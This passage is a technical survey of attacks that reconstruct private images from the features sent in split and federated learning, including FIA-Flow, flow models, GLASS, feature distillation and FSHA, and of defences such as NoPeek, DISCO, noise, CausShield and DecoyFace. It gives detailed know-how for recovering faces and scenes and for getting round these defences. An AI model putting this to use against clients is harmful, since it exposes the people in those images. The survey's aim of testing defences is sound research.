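In *DIA* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 40,000 images and their features to reconstruct 32-by-32 photos. Its reconstructions from a six-layer convolutional network split after layer 4 had an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for He and colleagues' decoder. With the split after layer 6, the scores were 0.50 and 0.43, and PSNR differed by only 0.3 dB.

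Reconstruction quality depended heavily on how the features entered the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues added a companion network that processes the features and passes them to every level of the model. When they instead used cross-attention, the usual way to give such models a text prompt, SSIM at layer 4 fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, attached a similar companion network, a ControlNet, to a pretrained diffusion model. They wanted to study how a classifier represents a photo, not to attack privacy, so they looked for realistic images with matching features rather than for the original. When they generated images from the last feature map of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the classifier's top label for the original was among its top five for the generated image in 94% of cases. This fell to 42% when they first averaged the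 features over all positions. Such averaging might let a client reveal less with little computation, if the server's task doesn't need the position information.

With CLIP, an attacker may hardly need to train anything. *TrustCLIP* (2026) uses an existing adapter that feeds CLIP's features to a frozen diffusion model in place of a text prompt. This works because both models learned from images paired with text. According to the paper, the threat is likely to grow as more language models receive images as such features.

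### FIA-Flow: align, then correct once

FIA-Flow, from November 2025, needs only queries and a single pass through each of its networks. An alignment network first turns the features $z$ into a Stable Diffusion-style latent $u_s$. Ren and colleagues trained this network so that $u_s$ is close to the photo's real latent $u_x = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$ and has a small pixel error when decoded. Decoding $u_s$ directly produces a blurry picture.

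A flow network then corrects the latent. Its paths run from $u_s$ to $u_x$ instead of from random noise, and the attack takes the whole path in one step:

$$\hat u = u_s + v(u_s, 0), \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{Dec}(\hat u).$$

In the two-pixel example, one full step produces grey. FIA-Flow avoids this by training its flow network on a second loss, which compares the decoded picture with the original using LPIPS and pixel error. With one step, it is therefore closer to an ordinary decoder with a perceptual loss and a very good starting point than to a sampler. It also uses no randomness, so each set of features gives exactly one picture.

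Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 ImageNet photos and their features, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives results for the third block in each of ResNet-50's four stages. LVLM-C is the share of reconstructions in which a vision-language model found the same main object as in the original photo.

| Stage | PSNR | Classifier finds the right object | LVLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.01 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
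| 2 | 29.65 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 26.29 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 20.31 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

Leakage barely falls over the first three stages and then drops sharply. The correction also lowers LPIPS more at deeper stages. It cut LPIPS from 0.157 to 0.100 at stage 1 and from 0.643 to 0.397 at stage 4, where the alignment network leaves more undetermined.

Even 128 training pairs were enough for a classifier to recognise 27.7% of the objects at stage 4. The result was the same with 1,024 pairs and higher with 256, so the differences between the smaller sets look like noise. These counts exclude the huge collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion, which contributed most of what the decoder learned. But an attacker gets the benefit of that training for free, and a few hundred queries would be hard to notice.

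The default single step understates the leak. Using five steps instead of one at stage 4 lowered PSNR by 0.7 dB but raised LVLM-C from 18.0% to 37.3%.

Ren and colleagues argue that random sampling suits this task badly because it is meant to produce variety, while the attacker wants one specific image. When they tried a diffusion version, a classifier recognised fewer than 5% of the objects. A year later, a flow model with a random start beat FIA-Flow on most measures.

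### A predicted starting cloud

That flow is the work of Perera and colleagues, from November 2026. Their criticism of earlier attacks is that these start either from noise unrelated to the features or from a single predicted point. The features usually fit many images, and how widely those images differ depends on the photo and on the place within it. They therefore predict a whole Gaussian distribution of starting points:

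$$u_0 = \mu(z) + A\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The centre $\mu(z)$ comes from a network trained with squared error, so it approximates the average latent of all images with these features. A further network predicts the matrix $A$, which sets the spread. With $r = u_1 - \mu(z)$ for the error of the centre, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|A^{-1}r\right\|^2 + \sum_k \log A_{kk}.$$

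The left-hand term penalises a spread too small for the errors, and the right-hand term penalises one that is too large. For a single number with spread $\sigma$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error.

The matrix also records which neighbouring values vary together. If the features don't determine whether an edge lies slightly further left or right, all the values along it should shift together, because independent noise would break up the edge. To keep $A$ manageable, Perera and colleagues allow such links only within a five-by-five window of positions.

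The flow then carries the starting point to a finished latent. Unlike FIA-Flow's network, this one also receives the features. Without them, the theory guarantees only that the outputs for all photos are collectively distributed like real images, not that the starting point for one photo leads to an image with that photo's features. The discriminator in the feature-space hijacking attack had the same limitation, since it compared collections of images rather than individual ones. Perera and colleagues feed in the features position by position, because a text-style prompt would give every part of the picture the same information.

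### Equal pixel error, very different pictures

They trained on 68,410 ImageNet photos of 512 by 512 pixels and tested on 4,474. The features came from five networks: ConvNeXt, Swin, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and PE. They retrained all the older methods under the same conditions. These are the results for ConvNeXt. The segmentation score measures how well a separate model finds the same objects in the reconstruction as in the original.

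| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Segmentation | LVLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | 20.85 | 0.648 | 106.2 | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 21.79 | 0.431 | 63.6 | 29.4% | 61.0% |
| FIA-Flow, one step | 21.86 | 0.201 | 6.4 | 62.7% | 72.4% |
| FeatInv | 15.17 | 0.346 | 8.7 | 52.7% | 61.7% |
| New flow, 20 steps | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.2 | 65.9% | 74.5% |

The plain decoder and the new flow have almost the same PSNR, 20.85 and 20.78 dB, which means a typical pixel is off by about 9% of the range from black to white. But LPIPS is 0.648 for the decoder and 0.171 for the flow, and the segmentation model finds almost six times as much in the flow's pictures. The decoder blurs whatever is uncertain, whereas the flow draws definite edges and textures, some of them slightly misplaced. An audit based on PSNR alone would rate the two attacks as equally dangerous.

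The plain decoder is a weak baseline, though. A decoder that minimised squared error would have the highest PSNR in the table, and this one trails FIA-Flow by a decibel. A fairer comparison is between one step and 20 steps of the new flow. With one step, it returns roughly the average image, with a PSNR of 21.87 dB and an LPIPS of 0.421. Taking 20 steps lowers PSNR by 1.1 dB and improves LPIPS to 0.171. That loss in PSNR is well below the 3 dB that perfect realism can require under the perception-distortion tradeoff.

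The new flow had the best LPIPS, DISTS and FID on all five networks, although on SigLIP 2 its LPIPS was only slightly better than that of FIA-Flow with five steps (0.197 against 0.199). The result is more convincing because FIA-Flow trains on a loss from the LPIPS family and the new flow doesn't. The new flow also trained faster on ConvNeXt, taking 56 hours on an A100 graphics card compared with 103 for FIA-Flow.

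Perera and colleagues then changed the starting point and kept everything else, again on ConvNeXt:

| Starting point | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to the features | 19.80 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 61.4% |
| Predicted centre alone | 21.24 | 0.262 | 11.7 | 44.4% |
| Centre plus the same noise everywhere | 20.87 | 0.175 | 4.5 | 63.2% |
| Centre plus predicted spread | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.2 | 65.9% |

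Starting from the centre alone gave the best PSNR but the worst score on every other metric. The two-pixel picture explains this too. Its centre is grey, and a flow that starts at exactly $d=0$ stays there because it is pulled equally in both directions. Adding a little noise moves the start off $d=0$, so the flow goes one way or the other.

Using the predicted spread works only slightly better than adding plain noise around the centre. Giving the flow network the features matters more, since LPIPS rose to 0.212 without them.

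### Defended and compressed features

Perera and colleagues repeated the ConvNeXt test on features that the client had altered. DISCO, a defence that learns which feature channels to delete, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.0 points. JPEG compression, applied to the features at very low quality, lowered it by 0.8 points. They trained every attack on the altered features, as an attacker who can query the protected system would.

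| Features | FIA-Flow, one step: LPIPS | FIA-Flow: segmentation | New flow: LPIPS | New flow: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.201 | 62.7% | 0.171 | 65.9% |
| DISCO | 0.260 | 55.0% | 0.227 | 60.2% |
| JPEG | 0.364 | 34.2% | 0.353 | 37.7% |

DISCO barely hindered either attack. Heavy compression, which isn't designed to protect privacy, hindered both far more and lost less than half as much accuracy. The comparison covers only one setting of each, so it doesn't show that compression is the better defence in general, but a purpose-built defence ought to beat this baseline.

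The paper reports that the new method's lead mostly grows when the features are altered, with the largest gain in FID. With JPEG, the new method's FID was 10.3, against 19.6 for the best older method. But FID is a poor measure of what leaked. In LPIPS, which compares reconstructions with the original inputs, the lead was 0.015 on unaltered features and 0.011 with JPEG. This suggests that when less information gets through, a better generator mainly makes the guesses look better.

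### Several answers to one message

Each new draw of $\epsilon$ gives another image for the same features. If five samples show the same dog on five different lawns, the features probably determine the dog but not the lawn. Searching from several starting codes in a GAN gives a rough version of this test, but those results may differ only because some searches stopped at poor local optima. A well-trained conditional flow should sample images in proportion to their probability given the features. The predicted spread also shows which regions are uncertain before any image is generated.

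Researchers used this kind of sampling to study networks before they used it in attacks. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) modeled the distribution of what a network discards, given its features. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) used a diffusion model to generate many images from one representation. Developers often train such representations to ignore changes like cropping, and many assumed that this training worked. The samples showed that the layers people normally use still record these changes, while a later layer used only in training mostly doesn't.

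Samples can agree on a detail that the features don't contain, because the detail is common in such pictures. In the skewed two-pixel case, a perfect sampler that receives only the sum will return (0,1) about nine times out of ten, because most pictures with that sum are (0,1). An auditor could check for this by also drawing samples without the features and looking for details that become more consistent once the features are added.

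The method also depends on the model's probabilities being right, which nobody has tested thoroughly for these attacks. Perera and colleagues drew five samples for each photo but report only their average scores, not how much the samples differed or whether the original lay within their range.

### Attack or service

Ren and colleagues conclude from FIA-Flow that split networks face a more severe threat than researchers had recognised. Perera and colleagues present much the same ability to invert features as useful. For example, a camera might send only features to a server that looks for intruders. If the server raises an alarm, a guard could invert the features to see the scene. The operator could also run new vision models on the recovered images without changing the camera. Perera and colleagues say that whether inversion is an attack or a service depends on who uses it. They accept that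 others may misuse their method and encourage work on stronger defences.

The technical point is sound, since the same network serves both purposes, but the design can't keep the two uses apart. A server that can show a guard the scene after an alarm can also show it when there is no alarm, so a client who relied on split inference for privacy would lose that privacy. The model also invents some of the detail in the sharp picture the guard sees, so the guard may act on a face or a number plate that was never there. Invented detail matters less to an attacker who only wants the gist. Showing the guard several samples, or marking the uncertain regions, would make such mistakes less likely.

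The evidence for either use is limited. The method assumes that the features keep the layout of the image, and Perera and colleagues tested it only on ImageNet photos. They did not measure whether a person in a reconstruction could be identified.

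## Defences tested against trained attackers

To keep its input private from the server, a client has to send features that reveal less. It can add noise, delete values or train its layers to leave out private detail. Each of these reduces accuracy if taken far enough, because the server needs information about the input to do its task. Cryptography can hide the features without that loss, but it takes far more computation.

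### How the defences work

The client adds noise by sending $z + \epsilon$, drawing a new $\epsilon$ for each input, for example from a Laplace distribution. Shredder, a more elaborate version, learns a small library of noise distributions (20 by default) that do little harm to the network's predictions, and samples from that library.

The client can delete values by applying dropout to the features, which sets each one to zero with a fixed probability. DISCO instead trains a filter to choose which whole channels to remove for each input. Clients usually train the model with the noise or deletions, because adding them only after training can reduce accuracy much more.

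NoPeek uses the distance correlation penalty that Zhu and colleagues also tried against SDAR. The client's layers train to minimise $\alpha_1\,\mathrm{dCor}(x, f(x)) + \alpha_2\,\ell_{\text{task}}$.

To calculate the distance correlation for a batch, the client measures the distance between every two images and the distance between their features. It centres both tables of distances by subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average. With $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ for the results,

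$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}} .$$

Distance correlation is high when images that differ a lot also have features that differ a lot. Lowering it doesn't necessarily remove information. Suppose the features were one large number for the label and thousands of tiny numbers that copy the pixels. The label would determine almost all of the distance between two feature vectors, so the distance correlation could be low. But an attacker could scale up the tiny numbers and recover the image.

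Adversarial learning trains the client against a simulated attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, give the objective as

$$\min_{f,\,h}\left(\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\phi}\, \mathcal{G}(f^{-1}_\phi)\right),$$

where $h$ stands for the server's layers and the gain $\mathcal{G}$ is higher the better a decoder with weights $\phi$ reconstructs the inputs. The decoder trains to raise the gain, while the client's layers train to lower it and keep the classifier accurate. The Siamese defence, a simpler idea, pulls together the features of images that share a label.

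Function secret sharing, a cryptographic option, needs two servers that do not cooperate. The client adds a random mask $r$ to its features $z$ and sends both servers $v = z + r$. Each server also receives one half of an encoded function, and neither half alone reveals the mask. The servers apply their halves to $v$, and their outputs add up to the layer's output for $z$. In the finite arithmetic these methods use, $v$ is equally likely to take any value whatever the photo shows, so a decoder can learn nothing about the photo from it. The guarantee fails if the servers pool their information. Jiang and colleagues, who designed the CausShield defence, set cryptographic methods aside because the extra computation and communication make training much longer.

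### Seven defences against the same attacks

In their paper on GLASS, Li and colleagues tested seven defences on the network that classifies celebrity photos as attractive or not. They split the network at block 3 and gave the server the defended network's weights. Without a defence, the network was 79.97% accurate.

Under the weakest of three NoPeek settings, accuracy was still 79.97%. GLASS reconstructed the photos with an SSIM of 0.554, and GLASS++ reached 0.678. The three older attacks scored lower, at 0.006 for He and colleagues' white-box search, 0.233 for LM and 0.376 for the inverse network. A defender who tested only those three would wrongly conclude that NoPeek protects the photos without reducing accuracy.

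NoPeek still helped, since the two attacks had reached 0.808 and 0.833 without it. The reduction is worth having because it doesn't lower accuracy, even though it is much smaller than the older attacks suggested.

The next table gives SSIM at the strongest setting of each defence.

| Defence | Accuracy | LM | Inverse network | GLASS | GLASS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.97% | 0.723 | 0.685 | 0.808 | 0.833 |
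| NoPeek | 78.56% | 0.178 | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.532 |
| DISCO | 79.04% | 0.205 | 0.314 | 0.431 | 0.576 |
| Adversarial learning | 78.13% | 0.427 | 0.342 | 0.686 | 0.763 |
| Laplace noise | 77.83% | 0.057 | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.524 |
| Dropout | 77.35% | 0.606 | 0.490 | 0.712 | 0.766 |
| Shredder | 77.73% | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.646 | 0.697 |
| Siamese | 77.56% | 0.335 | 0.553 | 0.731 | 0.797 |

Adversarial learning was trained against a decoder and mostly protected against attacks that use one. It halved the inverse network's score, from 0.685 to 0.342, but lowered the GLASS++ score only from 0.833 to 0.763. No other defence had as large a gap between the two trained attacks.

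Dropout failed because an attacker can see which features are zero, ignore them and match the rest. Shredder's noise was also recognisable. When Li and colleagues used 50 noise distributions, the noisy features fell into 50 clearly separate groups, so an attacker can work out which distribution the client used and allow for it.

Fresh Laplace noise was harder to overcome and gave GLASS++ its lowest score in the table, though it also reduced accuracy by 2.1 points. Plain GLASS scored below the inverse network under this noise, because its search fits the noise along with the features, while a trained decoder has learned to average over it. At the strongest NoPeek setting, GLASS also scored slightly below the inverse network on SSIM, but its LPIPS was still much better (0.414 against 0.618). The paper's claim that its methods breach all the defences therefore fits GLASS++ better than GLASS.

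Li and colleagues consider NoPeek and DISCO the most effective of the seven defences. DISCO removed 95% of the channels and lost less than one point of accuracy, which they attribute to the simplicity of the task. The network only had to answer a yes-or-no question about a face, so it could do without most of its channels. Telling thousands of people apart would require many more.

Part of the pattern arises because the strength of each defence was adjusted according to its effect on the inverse network. Choosing settings because one attack does badly makes the defence look better against that attack and makes other attacks look stronger by comparison. The table is therefore a slightly unfair comparison of the attacks, and its averages cover only 40 photos. A defender who tunes against whichever decoder is available makes the same mistake.

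### Why a defence can beat one decoder and not another

Suppose a client sends the brightness of one pixel, and the simulated decoder copies that number. The client can defeat this decoder by sending 1 minus the brightness. The decoder's error is then large, but the features contain as much information as before, and a decoder trained on the new features would recover the pixel perfectly.

The client can lower the loss in the minimax objective by scrambling private information in a way that the decoder used in training can't undo, without deleting it. This works because, in practice, training uses one decoder of a fixed design, which updates a few steps at a time and is always somewhat behind the client. If the decoder always adapted fully, scrambling wouldn't lower the loss, and the client would have to delete the information.

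Yang and colleagues built an attack on this weakness, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2022. The attacker can query the defended client but doesn't know its weights. The attack, called sensitive feature distillation, has three parts:

1. The attacker trains an undefended shadow model on their own images, for the same task.
2. They run those images through both networks and train a third network, the distiller, to turn the defended features into the shadow model's clean ones.
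3. They train a decoder on the distiller's output, and keep training the distiller alongside it.

The table gives results for a gender classifier on celebrity photos, where the client keeps two blocks of a ResNet-50. Each entry lists MSE, then SSIM.

| Defence | Ordinary decoder | With distiller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 / 0.785 | |
| Adversarial learning | 0.124 / 0.370 | 0.032 / 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.172 / 0.289 | 0.090 / 0.500 |
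| Dropout of 90% | 0.088 / 0.416 | 0.052 / 0.591 |

The paper's headline 74.2% improvement is the fall in MSE from 0.124 to 0.032. The ordinary decoder had also trained on defended features, so retraining alone isn't enough if the attacker's network or training method is weak. By the data processing inequality, the distiller can't add information about the photo, so whatever it recovered was already in the defended features and the ordinary decoder didn't recover it.

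The gain almost disappears at deeper splits. After the average pooling layer, the distiller lowered the error under adversarial learning by 1.6%, and at the first fully connected layer it made the attack slightly worse. The features there may lack the information needed to reconstruct the input, though a better attacker could again show otherwise.

Stronger settings protected more but lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with one block on the client, raising the adversarial weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 cut the ordinary decoder's SSIM from 0.945 to 0.309 and accuracy from 83.1% to 76.5%. The distiller raised the SSIM to 0.490. At $\lambda = 1$ the defence did not reduce the ordinary decoder's SSIM, which was 0.942 without it.

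The attacker doesn't need a close copy of the target model. Yang and colleagues' results barely changed when they attacked a VGG-16 using a ResNet-18 shadow model that was only 61% accurate.

### Distance correlation and differential privacy against FSHA

During split learning, the false gradients of the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) work directly against NoPeek's penalty.

On MNIST, a penalty weight of $\alpha_1 = 100$ had no effect on FSHA. A weight of 10,000 stopped it, but the penalty then outweighs the server's gradients so heavily that the client couldn't learn an honest task either. The server can also counter the penalty by sending larger gradients. When it multiplied its loss by 25, the attack succeeded even against these extreme weights. The server can also steer the client towards a code that has a low distance correlation but is still easy to invert, like the tiny pixel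 copies described earlier. A client could shrink the gradients it receives, but that would weaken an honest server's training too.

The penalty has more to offer against a passive attack such as SDAR.

*Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) found that differential privacy slowed FSHA but did not stop it. The client clipped its gradients and added noise to them before each update of its own layers, which is the standard way to train with differential privacy. On MNIST with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 10$, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 steps but very accurate after 100,000.

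The noise limits how much the client's finished weights can reveal about any one training image, but the client still sends the server the features of every image without noise. The attack only needs the weights to move far enough towards the server's target code, so the server doesn't have to learn anything from the weights themselves. Noise slows that movement, but more training steps make up for it.

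Gawron and Stubbings state in their abstract that the attack works "at arbitrarily set DP $\epsilon$ levels", which goes further than their results. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the error was still much higher after 100,000 steps, though it was falling, and they expected more steps to reduce it. But more steps would use more of the privacy budget, or require more noise per step to stay within it, so the extrapolation isn't safe. It also isn't clear that an honest server could train a useful model at that noise level.

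They had more success reducing the information in the photos themselves. When the client compressed celebrity photos to a few principal components (the main patterns of variation) before training, the people in the reconstructions were no longer identifiable, judging by example pictures, though some distinctive features could still show through. They recommend running the whole training process in a secure environment that allows only certified code. Clients can also check the gradients for signs of an attack, as SplitGuard and its successors do.

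### What theory can promise

All of this evidence comes from particular attacks, and someone may always find a better one. Several researchers have looked for guarantees that hold against every attacker.

Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, start from a client with a single linear layer, which sends $H = XW$ for images $X$ and weights $W$. Take any rotation $U$. A client with rotated images $XU$ and rotated starting weights $U^\top W$ sends

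$$(XU)(U^\top W) = XW,$$

which is exactly the same message. Under ordinary gradient descent, the two clients' weights stay rotated copies of each other, so their messages match at every later step too. The server can't tell which set of images is the real one. If the client applies a secret, fixed rotation before its first layer, this holds even for a server that sends false gradients and knows the layer's starting weights.

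For example, the picture (0.2, 0.8) with weights (1, 2) gives a weighted sum of 1.8. A quarter turn changes the picture to (−0.8, 0.2) and the weights to (−2, 1), which also give 1.8. But anyone who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can rule out the rotated picture, because it contains −0.8.

The theorem therefore applies only to an attacker who knows nothing about what the data look like. Semenov and colleagues state this condition plainly, but no server training a face recogniser meets it. Rotations also preserve distances, so an attacker who recovered the images up to a rotation would know which of them were alike. With a sufficiently varied set of known image-feature pairs, the attacker could work out the rotation.

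The experiments go further than the theorem, suggesting that attacks succeed because client networks are usually convolutional and that fully connected (dense) layers would resist them. FSHA reconstructed MNIST digits and images of clothing from a convolutional client but failed completely with a dense one. With the dense client, the decoder still worked on the attacker's own codes, but the adversarial training broke down, mapping different kinds of image to the same few codes.

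UnSplit also failed on a dense client. On MNIST, it found an image with almost exactly the right features, with an error of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but it was the wrong image. The dense network's accuracy was 98.42%, against 98.68% for the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, using an MLP-Mixer (an image network built from dense layers) lowered accuracy more, from 93.61% to 89.29%.

These results are encouraging for clients but not a guarantee. Semenov and colleagues tested UnSplit, which uses no public images, and FSHA, which depends on convolutional structure to match inputs to codes. They did not test a decoder trained on matched pairs, which Dosovitskiy and Brox had used to recover colours and rough positions from AlexNet's fully connected layers. Semenov and colleagues also recommend FID as the better measure of leakage, but on CIFAR-10 it rates the failed attack on the dense network as the more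 successful one (423 against 455, where lower is better).

Information theory gives a limit that does allow for what the attacker knows. If $H(x \mid z)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the $n$ pixel values once the features are known, then any reconstruction satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|x - \hat x\right\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2H(x \mid z)/n}.$$

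If a pixel is equally likely to have any brightness between 0 and 1, and the features reveal nothing about it, its differential entropy is 0, so the mean squared error is at least 0.059. The best guess, 0.5, has an error of 0.083.

The entropy of real photos is hard to measure. The usual method is to train a model to predict $x$ from $z$ and measure how uncertain its predictions are. A poor model's predictions are too uncertain, which overstates the entropy and makes the features look safer than they are. The estimate therefore depends on how good the trained model is, as in any test with a trained attacker. The limit also covers only pixel error.

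Another measure, InvLoss from 2025, is based on how strongly the features respond to small changes in the image. In the two-pixel example, the sum changes when both pixels get brighter, but not when one gets brighter and the other gets darker by the same amount. An attacker who recovers only what affects the sum gets the grey picture. As Jiang and colleagues present it, the main formula gives an upper bound on the best attacker's error, so it can show that features leak but not that they are safe.

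### CausShield: keep shapes, discard colours

Jiang and colleagues proposed CausShield in 2026 for vertical federated learning. Their idea is to send only the part of the features that matters for the task. To find it, the client makes an altered copy of each photo, with new colours but the same shapes. It then trains its layers so that each feature agrees between a photo and its copy, while different features stay uncorrelated. If $C$ is the table of correlations between the photo's features and the copy's, the loss is

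$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\| C - I \right\|^2 ,$$

which is zero when every feature matches itself perfectly and no other. A further network scores how much each feature contributes, and pushes the weaker ones to carry more. None of this needs labels, which the client in this setting doesn't have.

The table shows MSE, SSIM and the classifier's accuracy for defences tested against URVFL, the steering attack that uses labels. "Adaptive noise" is a defence that sets its noise using the analysis behind InvLoss.

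| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Adaptive noise, medium | 0.042 / 0.416 / 66.7% | 0.024 / 0.463 / 55.7% |
| Adaptive noise, strong | 0.053 / 0.304 / 58.3% | 0.030 / 0.397 / 49.0% |
| CausShield | 0.069 / 0.415 / 69.2% | 0.070 / 0.410 / 58.5% |

On CIFAR-10, reconstructions have the same SSIM under CausShield and medium noise, but CausShield keeps 2.5 points more accuracy, a real but modest advantage. Its lead in MSE is larger, perhaps because the client learns to discard colour, and wrong colours greatly increase pixel error. CausShield deliberately keeps shapes, which are a large part of what makes a face identifiable. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 56.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 as almost negligible.

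The other attack they tested, UnSplit, is a weak test of a defence. Even without a defence, its errors on their example CIFAR-10 photos ranged from 0.048 to 0.082, around the error a plain grey picture would give.

Neither attacker used knowledge of CausShield. URVFL keeps adjusting to the features it receives, but a server could also run its own public photos through CausShield and train a decoder on the results. Jiang and colleagues report no such attack. They also didn't test SDAR, although they describe it as one of the two strongest attacks.

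The proof that reconstruction becomes infeasible is inconclusive because it relies on the features responding only weakly to changes in the photo. A client could make them respond a thousand times more weakly by multiplying them all by 0.001, but without noise or rounding, an attacker could undo this by multiplying them by 1,000.

### DecoyFace: send the attacker to someone else

DecoyFace, also from 2026, makes decoders return a convincing picture of the wrong person. Ren and colleagues first train a decoder and measure which combinations of the 64 feature channels most affect its output. The client replaces the 32 most influential combinations with those of another person, the decoy. It divides the rest into 16 groups, keeps three from the real user, chosen at random each time, and fills the other 13 from a bank of 5,000 other photos. The server removes the decoy's part, rescales what remains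 and passes it to a recogniser trained on such mixtures.

Recognition remained good, with 99.77% accuracy on LFW, a standard test of whether two photos show the same person, and 97.20% on AgeDB, where the photos show people at different ages. Decoders almost never recovered the right face from the protected features.

The data those decoders were trained on matters a great deal, and two things suggest that it consisted of unprotected features. First, Ren and colleagues assume an attacker who queries the client, and they define the queried features as the encoder's output before any mixing. Second, the reconstructions look like the decoy. A decoder trained on protected features, with the real user's photo as the target, would learn to ignore the decoy's part because it is unrelated to the target, so it would not reproduce the decoy's face.

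An attacker who can query a working DecoyFace client could train a decoder on the protected features it produces. The decoder would have to work out which three groups belong to the user, which is difficult, but the server's recogniser evidently identifies people from the same mixture, so the message still contains the information that distinguishes one face from another. By design, the server also learns who the user is, so DecoyFace can hide only what they look like in a particular photo.

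Ren and colleagues argue that attackers try harder when they see visible distortion than when they see a convincing face. This deception works only on attackers who haven't heard of the method. FaceObfuscator, an older defence in their comparison, kept both decoders from producing any image that passed as a face, with 99.08% accuracy on LFW. That may be the better result for a user who cares more about privacy than about hiding the defence, if it holds against a retrained attacker.

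### What a convincing test would include

The attacker should know the defence and train on protected features, with the original photos as targets. If the client uses random noise or random groups, the decoder should be trained on many draws. It should also be able to combine several messages about the same scene. If a camera sends 100 frames of a still room, each with fresh noise, the server can average them and reduce the noise to a tenth.

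A reasonable minimum for testing a defence would be four attacks: a large plain decoder, a decoder with a distiller, a search through a pretrained generator, and a flow model. The defender should choose the settings using some of these attacks and report results on the others, just as researchers test a classifier on images it wasn't trained on. Defences used during split learning should also be tested against a server that sends false gradients and adjusts their size.

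The results should be compared with a guess made without the features and with crude compression, which DISCO failed to beat in Perera and colleagues' test. The task should also be hard enough to need detailed features, since almost any defence appears to preserve accuracy when the server only has to make a yes-or-no prediction.

Finally, the scores should measure what the client wants to hide. For faces, that means the re-identification rate over all the photos, not just those whose reconstructions pass as faces. The test should report the worst cases as well as the average.
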